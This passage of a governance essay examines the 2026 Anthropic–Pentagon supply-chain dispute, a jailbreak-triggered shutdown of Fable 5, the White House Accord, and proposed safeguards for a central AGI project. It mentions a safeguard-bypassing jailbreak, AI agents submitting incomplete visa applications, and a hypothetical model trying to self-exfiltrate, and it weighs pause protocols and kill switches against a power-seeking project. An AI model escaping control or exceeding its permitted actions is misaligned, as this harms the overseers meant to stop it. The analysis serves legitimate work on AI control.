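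Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that anyone doing business with the military had to cut all commercial ties with the company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in March that this meant a firm could lose its defence contracts for running a customer service chatbot on Claude. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the company received notice the following day. The government had never applied this label to an American company.

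The department had a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a supplier the armed forces depend on keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the model will do. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's fear that a model might refuse requests during an operation and so lead to deaths. Claude had refused to answer questions from some researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would break its terms. Another point in the department's favour is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

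Anthropic answered that the refusals came from its ordinary commercial model, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using, and that it had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides therefore agreed that the department could stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about whether it could do anything more.

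### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress had assigned challenges under the two laws to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called her decision a disgrace and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

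On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misapplied the law on supply chain risks. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three measures. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door once the department was using it. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and were still discussing work with its new model, Mythos.

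The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

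Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings could stand. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate one. The Washington majority held that manipulation need not be malicious, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could by itself limit the department's operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malice.

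The majority also found that Hegseth made the designation because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Lin had concluded the reverse from the same record. Her explanation fits the original measures better, since fear of a model failing in battle would not explain stopping the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the designation that survived, which covers only work on defence contracts. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department had retreated from the broader ban in court by conceding that contractors could use Claude for other work.

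Lin has permanently blocked one designation, but the other remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and courts reject most such requests.

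### Eighteen days without Fable 5

While these cases continued, the government used a different power against Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the company launched Fable 5, the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that this appears to be the first time Washington has forced a commercial AI product offline.

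Most of what the public knows about the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. In a demonstration, it had seen someone use the method to find a few minor software flaws. Those flaws were already known, and other companies' public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

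Anthropic was describing an order against its own product, and it had a strong commercial reason to play down the danger. Officials who cited national security could defend acting quickly. Anthropic itself thought that no developer could make a model immune to every jailbreak, and that someone would probably find one that worked very broadly. An official who hears of a new method cannot know immediately whether it is that broad, and testing it on easy flaws does not show how it would perform on hard ones. If, to use an invented figure, misuse through a broad jailbreak would do 50 times as much harm as suspending the model, then suspension is worthwhile when there is more than a 2 percent chance that the jailbreak is broad.

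This argument justifies acting quickly, but not withholding the reasons from the company that has to fix the fault. It also gets weaker each day, as officials have more time to test the method. An order that lapsed after three days unless officials produced evidence would have kept most of the benefit. Export controls were an odd tool, since Americans can misuse a jailbreak too. Officials may have chosen them because no other law let them act that fast. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in how the United States uses these controls.

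Access began to return after about eighteen days. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises Anthropic's announcement that it would restore Fable 5 gradually. The government had cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations, and Anthropic would arrange wider access with officials. Anthropic also said that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

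Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells its own AI models. When Anthropic's models go offline, Amazon gains as a competitor and loses as an investor, so it is hard to infer its motives from its interests alone. Reporting a flaw is also different from asking for a recall. The episode supports the critics' claim that rival companies find one another's mistakes. But the benefit of such reports depends on what happens next, and in June the government went from a disputed report to a worldwide shutdown without a public investigation.

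### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies promised to set up strong internal controls to track what their AI can do, with teams to run the controls and an independent committee to supervise the teams. They also promised to cooperate with independent auditors. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

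On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

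The Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, so the recommendations would be due in mid-February 2027. At that meeting, its members commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules. However, they had warned companies that week that the government would not tolerate late incident reports.

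Their first case again involved Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Clayton cited the incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, and said companies are responsible if their products break into websites. He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". A reporting duty could shorten delays like the one after OpenAI's break-in at the Australian portal.

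Michael is building the reporting system. He negotiated for the department in its dispute with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. Anthropic would therefore have to report its failures to an official whose department has argued in court that it cannot trust the company. A company in that position may report as little as the rules allow. The government could easily fix this by giving the work to an agency that has no dispute with any developer.

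On 3 December the Force agreed the first dates with the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for checking, among other things, that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways, all by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by that date to review whether they have kept to the accord.

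Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company will face no penalty for missing these dates. The public can at least see which companies meet them. An auditor that the company hires, and can presumably replace, is a weak outside check, and so is a committee drawn from the company's own board. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. The administration banned one company's products across the government in February, but by December it was leaving most safety decisions to the companies.

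### Which complaints better procedure would answer

The complaints about the government's conduct concern either how it made decisions or the power it had to make them.

| Complaint | Episode | Could better procedure cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials gave no specific reasons | June order | Yes: require written reasons, with secret details going to a judge |
| They decided first and supplied reasons later | Supply chain designation | Yes, if courts cancel decisions made this way |
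| They gave little or no notice | Both | Partly: the law already required notice of the designation |
| The company had no quick appeal | June order | Yes: set up a technical panel or court that can rule within days |
| They punished a company for disagreeing | February ban, in Lin's view | Partly: courts can cancel a punishment, but companies may still fear the next one |
| Everything depended on one president | All | Not unless someone else has to agree |

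The missing notice shows how hard it is to fix even a simple fault. Congress had already required advance notice in the 2018 law. The department skipped it, and the Washington court called the error harmless because Anthropic did get to respond and its answers had not changed Hegseth's mind. If that ruling stands, officials will have little reason to give notice next time. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials from both parties call the process a sham and point out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it. By the cost test, the controller evaded a safeguard, so far without consequence under the 2018 law. If the full court enforced the rule, that would be good evidence that procedure can work.

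The government's leverage is harder to remove because the government buys AI, controls its export and enforces the law against companies that sell it. A company that depends on the government's goodwill in one of these areas has reason to give way in another. The former officials argue that no developer can promise to keep its safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to designation as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the Washington court's reasoning would also cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. Congress could narrow the law to exclude such cases, but it could not stop companies from trying to guess what a president wants.

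The government has this leverage even with several developers, so central control of AI did not create it. But a single project would change its effect. Anthropic could survive losing the government's business because it had other customers. The head of a state-owned developer who refused the same two uses could be fired.

All these events happened under one president, and a defender of central control can reply that another might have shown more restraint. That is a fair point under the management test, since one administration provides no comparison. But a national project would probably outlast the president who founded it. If one administration in five would abuse such a project, the chance that at least one of the next five would do so is 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5). If the figure is one in fifty, the chance is about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and the true figure depends on what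 an outsider could do to stop a president. Such outside checks matter all the more because the largest routes to a takeover in nonplus's estimate involve heads of government.

### Whether the checks would survive state ownership

Courts were the most effective check in 2026, but they could act only when somebody brought a case. Anthropic was well placed to do so, with money, lawyers, a right to free speech and income from other customers. A government laboratory could not sue its own government for retaliation. Its employees could, but with weaker protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A scientist who told a superior that a model was unfit for autonomous weapons would usually be speaking as part of the job, and so would not be protected by the First Amendment.

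Courts were also slow. Lin paused the February measures after 27 days and gave her final ruling after six months, while the June suspension ended in 18 days. A company with a newly launched model may do better to negotiate than to sue, even if it would win the case.

Laws that Congress had passed years earlier shaped both disputes. The two courts reached different results largely because one law uses the term "adversary" and the other "any person". Congress had also exempted decisions under the main export-control law from most of the ordinary judicial review of government agencies, which left companies few ways to challenge them. Congress could change these laws, but the president did not need its vote for the February ban, the June order or the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the September meeting with the companies, but his attendance did not limit the president's power.

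State ownership might strengthen this check. Congress would vote on the project's budget, could insist on confirming its head and could question its staff under oath. It could also ban particular uses by law, and a law would have more democratic authority than a clause in Anthropic's contract. Defenders of central control are right that public ownership would give Congress powers it lacks over private companies. But legislators would have to be willing to use those powers against a president, quite possibly from their own party, and would rely on the project for much of their information.

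Rival companies both weakened and helped Anthropic. Hegseth could risk threatening it because he had other suppliers, and OpenAI had a new Pentagon deal by the day after the ban. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, and so did several trade associations. In June, customers could use rivals' models instead, and Anthropic could show that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. This was its best argument, and nobody could have made the comparison if there had been only one developer.

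If the government had owned that developer, the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons might have stayed inside the government. The department would have had no supplier to worry about, which is an advantage during a war. But the public learned of the disagreement largely because a private company could refuse, publish its reasons and go to court. The government's strongest arguments also became public because it had to defend itself in court.

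### Several developers under a stronger state

China's government directs the country's AI developers without merging them. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public, and to keep the output in line with "core socialist values". A 2017 law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. In November 2020, regulators halted a huge share sale by the financial company Ant Group ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. They also had financial reasons to worry about Ant's lending, much as Hegseth had an operational argument against Anthropic. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company there would be unlikely to win a ruling like Lin's.

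Even so, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and others compete on price and quality, make many of their own technical choices and publish weights that people abroad can examine. Chinese users and foreign researchers benefit from that competition. But it does much less to protect a company that wants to refuse the state a particular use of its model, because its rivals are under the same authority and none of them can appeal to an independent judge.

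## Designs meant to keep central control and remove its failures

If a failure of central control is an implementation flaw, somebody should be able to describe a central project that avoids it. Several researchers have tried, and there are four questions to ask about each design: which failure it would remove, who could repeal it, what they would lose by repealing it, and whether it works by dividing control. The third question matters because powerful people find it hard to make promises that others can believe. The fourth matters because, if a remedy works by sharing power, the critics of central control are partly right.

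### Seven features of a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, then proposed seven safety features for a US government project that would control all American AGI development. Most of the features deal with mistakes and suppressed warnings. She treats the dangers of concentrated power as out of scope, though she thinks they deserve serious attention.

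Her rules on information escalation would send the technical staff's regular reports to the project's leaders, its auditors and a risk team. Staff would also have to report whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. An employee who thought the project was taking a dangerous risk could bring the case to a panel outside their chain of command, which would have to settle the dispute, and could appeal its decision. She borrows the idea from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses three-person panels. She also wants to widen whistleblower protection. To be protected, contractors now have to report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for AI. She would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

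Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause protocols, any technical employee could halt a training run by telling one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power, with a cord that stops the production line. Halts longer than about an hour would need approval from more senior people, which she thinks would limit the damage a saboteur could do by misusing the rule. The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before using a new model internally or connecting it to more systems. To continue, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.

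The civilian-led board would judge the safety cases and have to approve each internal use of a new model and each larger training run. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing its members as the government chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Unlike that body, which can only make recommendations, her board would have a veto. An independent veto makes a dangerous approval less likely if the reviewers don't share the same errors. She would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to the government, but admits that fear of a rival could still affect how much risk the members accept.

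The auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules. They could work under a special inspector general, an official with legal power to demand records. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint, so that the people who wanted to proceed would not also be the ones assessing the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there is no established method for making such estimates.

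A geopolitics division would track China's progress and plan for crises. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. She would therefore keep the division separate from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The division would also prepare for a coup by people inside the project. She suggests responding with an emergency shutdown or military intervention, which would work only if the plotters controlled neither the machines nor the armed forces.

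Her verification project would address the race between countries, which no country can end just by managing its own AI development better. A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, such as chips that block forbidden computations. She cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated work.

Finally, the project would limit automated research. The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have and how far they could speed up their own development. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. This limit would keep humans in charge, but it would slow the project more than any of her other rules, so an impatient project head would have a strong reason to drop it.

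Hastings-Woodhouse expects that following all these rules would delay AGI, because nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems far more capable than today's. She wants the project to accept the delay. Accepting it would be difficult for a project that Congress had funded to reach AGI first.

### A halted run and an impatient head

Suppose an engineer sees a model in training try to copy itself out of the data centre. The engineer tells the designated colleague, who stops the run. Within an hour, the engineer's team sends a written justification to the auditors and the risk team, and a few hours later the matter reaches the board. The head of the project believes China is three months behind and orders the run to resume.

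In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the head has no authority to do this. Staff would have to make a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. On a five-member board with a two-thirds threshold, four members would have to agree, so two could keep the run halted. The geopolitics division might find that China was really nine months behind, and the risk team might put the chance of losing control at 5 percent. Both findings would strengthen the board's position, but neither group could stop the run on its own.

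A head who defied the board would need the designated colleague to restart the machines, but the project appoints that colleague, so the head might find a more obedient one. The auditors would probably notice, but the public might not hear for about eight months, because an inspector general's regular reports go to Congress every six months and become public within 60 days. The run could be over by then. For flagrant problems, American law also requires the head of the agency to pass an inspector's report to Congress within seven days. That might be soon enough, but the report would go through the agency's head, who could be the person who gave the order.

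The outcome then depends on the president. A president who sided with the board could order a halt and dismiss the head, but one who wanted the run to continue could try to replace the board's members. Recent events suggest this would be easy. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the existing body most like the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. In January 2025 he had dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

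The seven features would therefore restrain a reckless head much more than they would restrain a president who agreed with that head. Congress could make defiance harder, for instance by cutting off training funds whenever the board had too few members to vote. But a later Congress could repeal that rule, and courts would have to act before the training run ended.

Critics also doubt that the right people would be in charge. One reader commenting online on Forethought's note about a single Western project predicted that Trump would appoint somebody who didn't understand or care about the dangers. One of the note's authors replied to another reader that an ordinary government project would probably be little better than the companies, but that a well-designed one run by responsible people could be far better. If so, much of the benefit would depend on who was appointed, which the project's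 design could influence but not fully control.

### Centralising only the most dangerous work

Another approach is to centralise less. Under one plan, a project would only train models and test their safety, and more than five companies would adapt and sell the models. The law would forbid the project to do anything beyond training and testing, so it could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. Western companies would also stop racing one another to larger training runs.

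This plan would prevent the hoarding of the best models. A government could repeal it, but companies whose income depended on access would fight back, so repeal would be harder than cancelling an internal rule. However, the companies would have no say over training, and they might even be pleased if the head restarted the halted run, because they would get a better model to sell. The project would also have the newest models before anyone else and could use them to build AI research agents, so it is unclear whether a legal ban could limit its power.

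Sharing the models would also give thieves more targets. A participant in the same discussion supposed that a thief had a 50 percent chance of stealing from one central project, or a 33 percent chance of stealing from each of three less attractive projects. The chance of at least one theft would then rise to 70 percent (1 − 0.67^3). The figures are invented and the calculation assumes independent attempts, but the same calculation would apply to companies that each held a copy of the weights.

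Work could also be divided by capability. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* recommends that an international project speed up helpful abilities as well as manage dangerous ones. As summarised in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the project would mainly restrict the ability to do AI research and promote abilities such as forecasting and ethical reasoning. Companies could then keep developing most kinds of AI, which would reduce both the concentration of power and their opposition to the plan. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically possible, because a model that is good at programming and mathematics for other purposes will probably be useful for AI research too.

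### An international project with an American majority

A coalition of governments could own the central project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its design on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to do the work and ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent.

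Votes would be proportional to equity, and the United States would hold enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. This power to block would address the danger that one country uses superintelligence to impose a dictatorship on its own people or on everybody else.

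Small details could undo this protection. Companies and individuals may buy part of the 23 percent, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought all of it, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote, which is enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The founders' separate vote would then be the only real limit on American power, but the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note omits it. The note says that many of its specifics are surely wrong.

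Resuming a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the American government could order the halted run to continue unless the members' agreed safety policy forbade it. The other founders would have to rely on physical checks. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock a model without six of the nine. Encryption would protect stored copies best, because a data centre must be able to use the weights while the model is training or running.

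A kill switch that one country can use alone creates the opposite danger, that the country will shut the project down by mistake or for its own advantage. Suppose each of the eight other founders had an independent 5 percent chance of doing this in a given year. The chance that at least one did so that year would be 34 percent (1 − 0.95^8). Requiring several countries to act together would greatly reduce that risk, but would also slow a justified shutdown.

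The United States might accept these limits in return for money, skilled staff and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips. These incentives would be strongest before AGI existed, and they would weaken if AI let the United States replace what its allies supplied. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The members might therefore have to renegotiate when the United States needed its allies least.

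Forethought tentatively considers this the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and more concentrated power than under well-regulated companies. It published the work as unfinished and does not plan to pursue it. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly objects that many international schemes to restrain AI tend to concentrate power and centralise development.

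### An allied partnership under American command

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, gives allies less formal power in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes a US-led partnership similar to the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, in which allied governments share the costs and receive different levels of access. The partnership would start with a pilot and grow if that succeeded. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, but governments would not ban private training runs. Licensed companies and public agencies in the member countries could adapt the partnership's models.

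The American government would probably make the final decisions after informing or consulting its allies. Belfield expects formal voting to cause deadlock or to leave the United States outvoted, which it would not accept. The allies would influence the project mainly by threatening to leave. He argues that the project would still be safer than a secret national one, because several parliaments would debate its budget and a large training run would be hard to hide from the partners.

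Those are useful protections against secrecy and surprise, but they would do little about the halted run. The allies would hear about the order to resume and could object or stop supplying chips, but the project could finish the run with the chips it already had. Belfield ranks the partnership above both private and national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the advantage in resisting misuse depends on allies being willing to leave a project they rely on.

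*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) explains why an ally might find it hard to leave. Countries that depend on American or Chinese systems risk data theft, interrupted services and being denied the best models, while countries that avoid those systems may become weaker. An ally that left would face the same choice. This objection applies less to Forethought's plan, because the project's founding members would have votes and physical control over some of the machines.

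### Companies with owners around the world

Another way to divide power is to leave AGI development to companies but spread their ownership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in these companies. The host government would still regulate them and could block an unsafe product or halt development. It would also promise not to seize them, and the companies would make seizure harder by placing some of their data centres and intellectual property abroad.

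The design could have one company or several, and Bostrom doesn't favour either. With one company, the government could restrict rivals' access to chips and exempt the favoured company from antitrust law. That would be centralised control under private ownership. With several, the design would be close to the present arrangement, so any benefit from competition between them would be an argument for distributed control.

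Bostrom writes most about the consequences of repeal. A government that seized the company would anger influential investors at home and abroad, and foreign governments might take over the data centres on their territory. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys to the data centres in the host country, and those data centres would keep running only while enough key-holders sent regular messages of approval. In his example, any two-thirds of the key-holders could stop the data centres by withholding their messages, but no country could do so alone.

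Bostrom also argues that shareholding would spread influence more widely than nationalisation. He estimates that global share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. An American national project would score 0.96 even if all Americans had equal influence and foreigners had none. Both distributions are very unequal, and voting power can be more unequal than share ownership. In his illustration, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand. If founders owned 1 percent of the company in thousand-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes (1,000 of 1,099). Bostrom would like voting power to be widely spread too, but notes that a few people hold controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta even though anyone can buy shares in those companies.

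Wide ownership would do little to stop the halted run from resuming. Shareholders might welcome the order to resume if it brought profits sooner, since their stake gives them more reason to protect the company's property than the public's safety. The host government could intervene, but Bostrom thinks ordinary regulation may be too slow for fast-moving AI, so officials might have to work inside the company. He also expects rival countries to keep their own projects, though perhaps with less urgency.

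### Selling internal models and training AI to obey the law

Cotra proposes two rules for the leading AI companies. Both could also apply to a central project. Her access rule would require a developer to offer any model it used internally for sale. This targets exclusive access, one of the conditions that make a coup easier. Auditors, rival companies and courts could then use the same model to defend themselves against its maker.

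Outsiders who can buy access to a model are still not equal to its developer, because the developer could run a million copies while a court could afford a hundred. A model may also be safe for a few trusted engineers to use but dangerous if anyone can buy access. The developer would then have to stop using it internally, which is a strong safeguard but a large sacrifice, or the regulator would have to grant an exception. If exceptions were frequent, developers would again have exclusive access.

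Cotra's other rule would require developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter developed this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and they call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A law-following agent would refuse an order to break core parts of criminal or constitutional law, as a soldier or official should.

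Such agents could replace some of the protection lost when a ruler no longer needs human helpers. They would also strengthen the board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design. If Congress had given the board authority over training, the order to restart the halted run would be illegal, and the AI systems operating the data centre would refuse to carry it out. But if the pause were only an internal policy, the order would be lawful and the systems would obey it.

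The rule therefore works only as well as the law and the people who interpret it. A president's lawyers might declare the order legal, and an AI system would have to decide whether to believe them before a court had ruled. A government that controlled the legislature could change the law first. Law-following AI would give little protection in a country whose laws require organisations to help the state with surveillance. Whoever controls training could also build a replacement without the limit, so Cotra wants a third party to check compliance with both rules.

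A reader replied to Cotra that full or partial nationalisation was more likely than an all-powerful company, and that the executive branch would then decide what frontier AI is trained to do and which models are released. In that case, the third party would have to be independent of the government as well as the developer.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Failure it would address | Who could repeal it | What repeal would cost them | Does it divide control? |
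|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Warnings that never reach the top | The project's head; Congress for legal protections | Little, if the project is secret | No |
| Pause protocols | Haste and slow reactions to danger | The project's head, unless they are law | Protests and resignations | Slightly: staff can impose short halts |
| Board with binding authority | One person's mistaken approval | Congress, or a president who replaces its members | A fight in Congress and the courts | Yes, over training |
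| Audit and risk monitoring | Hidden breaches and biased estimates | The president, by dismissing the auditors | Bad publicity, perhaps a lawsuit | No: auditors only report |
| Geopolitics division | Haste caused by false beliefs about a rival | The president | Little | No |
| Verification project | The race between countries | Congress or the president | The chance of a treaty that rivals would trust | Only after a treaty |
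| Limits on automated research | Research too fast for people to check | The board, or whoever controls it | Little at first, since the project would speed up | Yes, through the board |
| One trainer, many sellers | Hoarding of the best models | The government | Opposition from companies that need access | Yes, over release and use |
| International project | Domination by one country | The United States, by taking over the data centres | Allies' money and chips, perhaps a shutdown | Yes, over major decisions |
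| Allied partnership | Secret decisions by one government | The United States | The allies' departure | Barely |
| Open global investment | Seizure by a government and narrow ownership | The host government | Angry investors and lost assets abroad | Yes, between company and state |
| Sale of internal models | Exclusive access to the best AI | The legislature or regulator | Opposition from customers | Yes, over access |
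| Law-following AI | An AI workforce that helps its leader seize power | Whoever controls training or the law | Exposure, if outsiders can check | Yes, by giving courts and legislators a say |

Remedies that leave control undivided mostly help a well-meaning leader learn about dangers and avoid mistakes, and they are the easiest to repeal. Remedies that are hard to repeal usually divide control by giving someone else a vote, a key or a copy of the model.

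### What organisations have already tried

Several of these remedies have been tried in other fields. Government agencies run dissent panels, but according to Hastings-Woodhouse, fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using them, and some agencies have retaliated despite their own rules against it. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods of verifying a nuclear treaty, which shows that rivals can cooperate on verification while they compete. That experiment measured underground explosions, whereas the computations for a forbidden training run leave no such physical trace, and inspectors might not be able to tell them from permitted ones.

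Separating the people who promote a technology from those who check it has a mixed record. Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission did not prevent a warning from getting lost before Three Mile Island.

Intelsat is the most encouraging precedent for an international project, since it built its network and paid its members a return. Bostrom notes that the United States dominated it at first but other countries gained power over time, which suggests that a leading state will sometimes accept a smaller role. But no member could have used satellites to make itself independent of the others, as the owner of superintelligence might. Intelsat also did not prevent competition, since the Soviet Union and its allies built their own network. The F-35 programme shows that allies will pay for a project they do not control, although Belfield acknowledges that it is notorious for delays and rising costs.

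No government has tried a board with binding authority over frontier training, model weights divided among countries, or foreign kill switches in its data centres. Nobody has shown that AI systems will reliably refuse illegal orders from the people who train them. Companies could begin testing that now. Outside auditors could set up a simulated data centre, have a board halt a training run, and see whether the AI systems obey a message from the chief executive to restart it.
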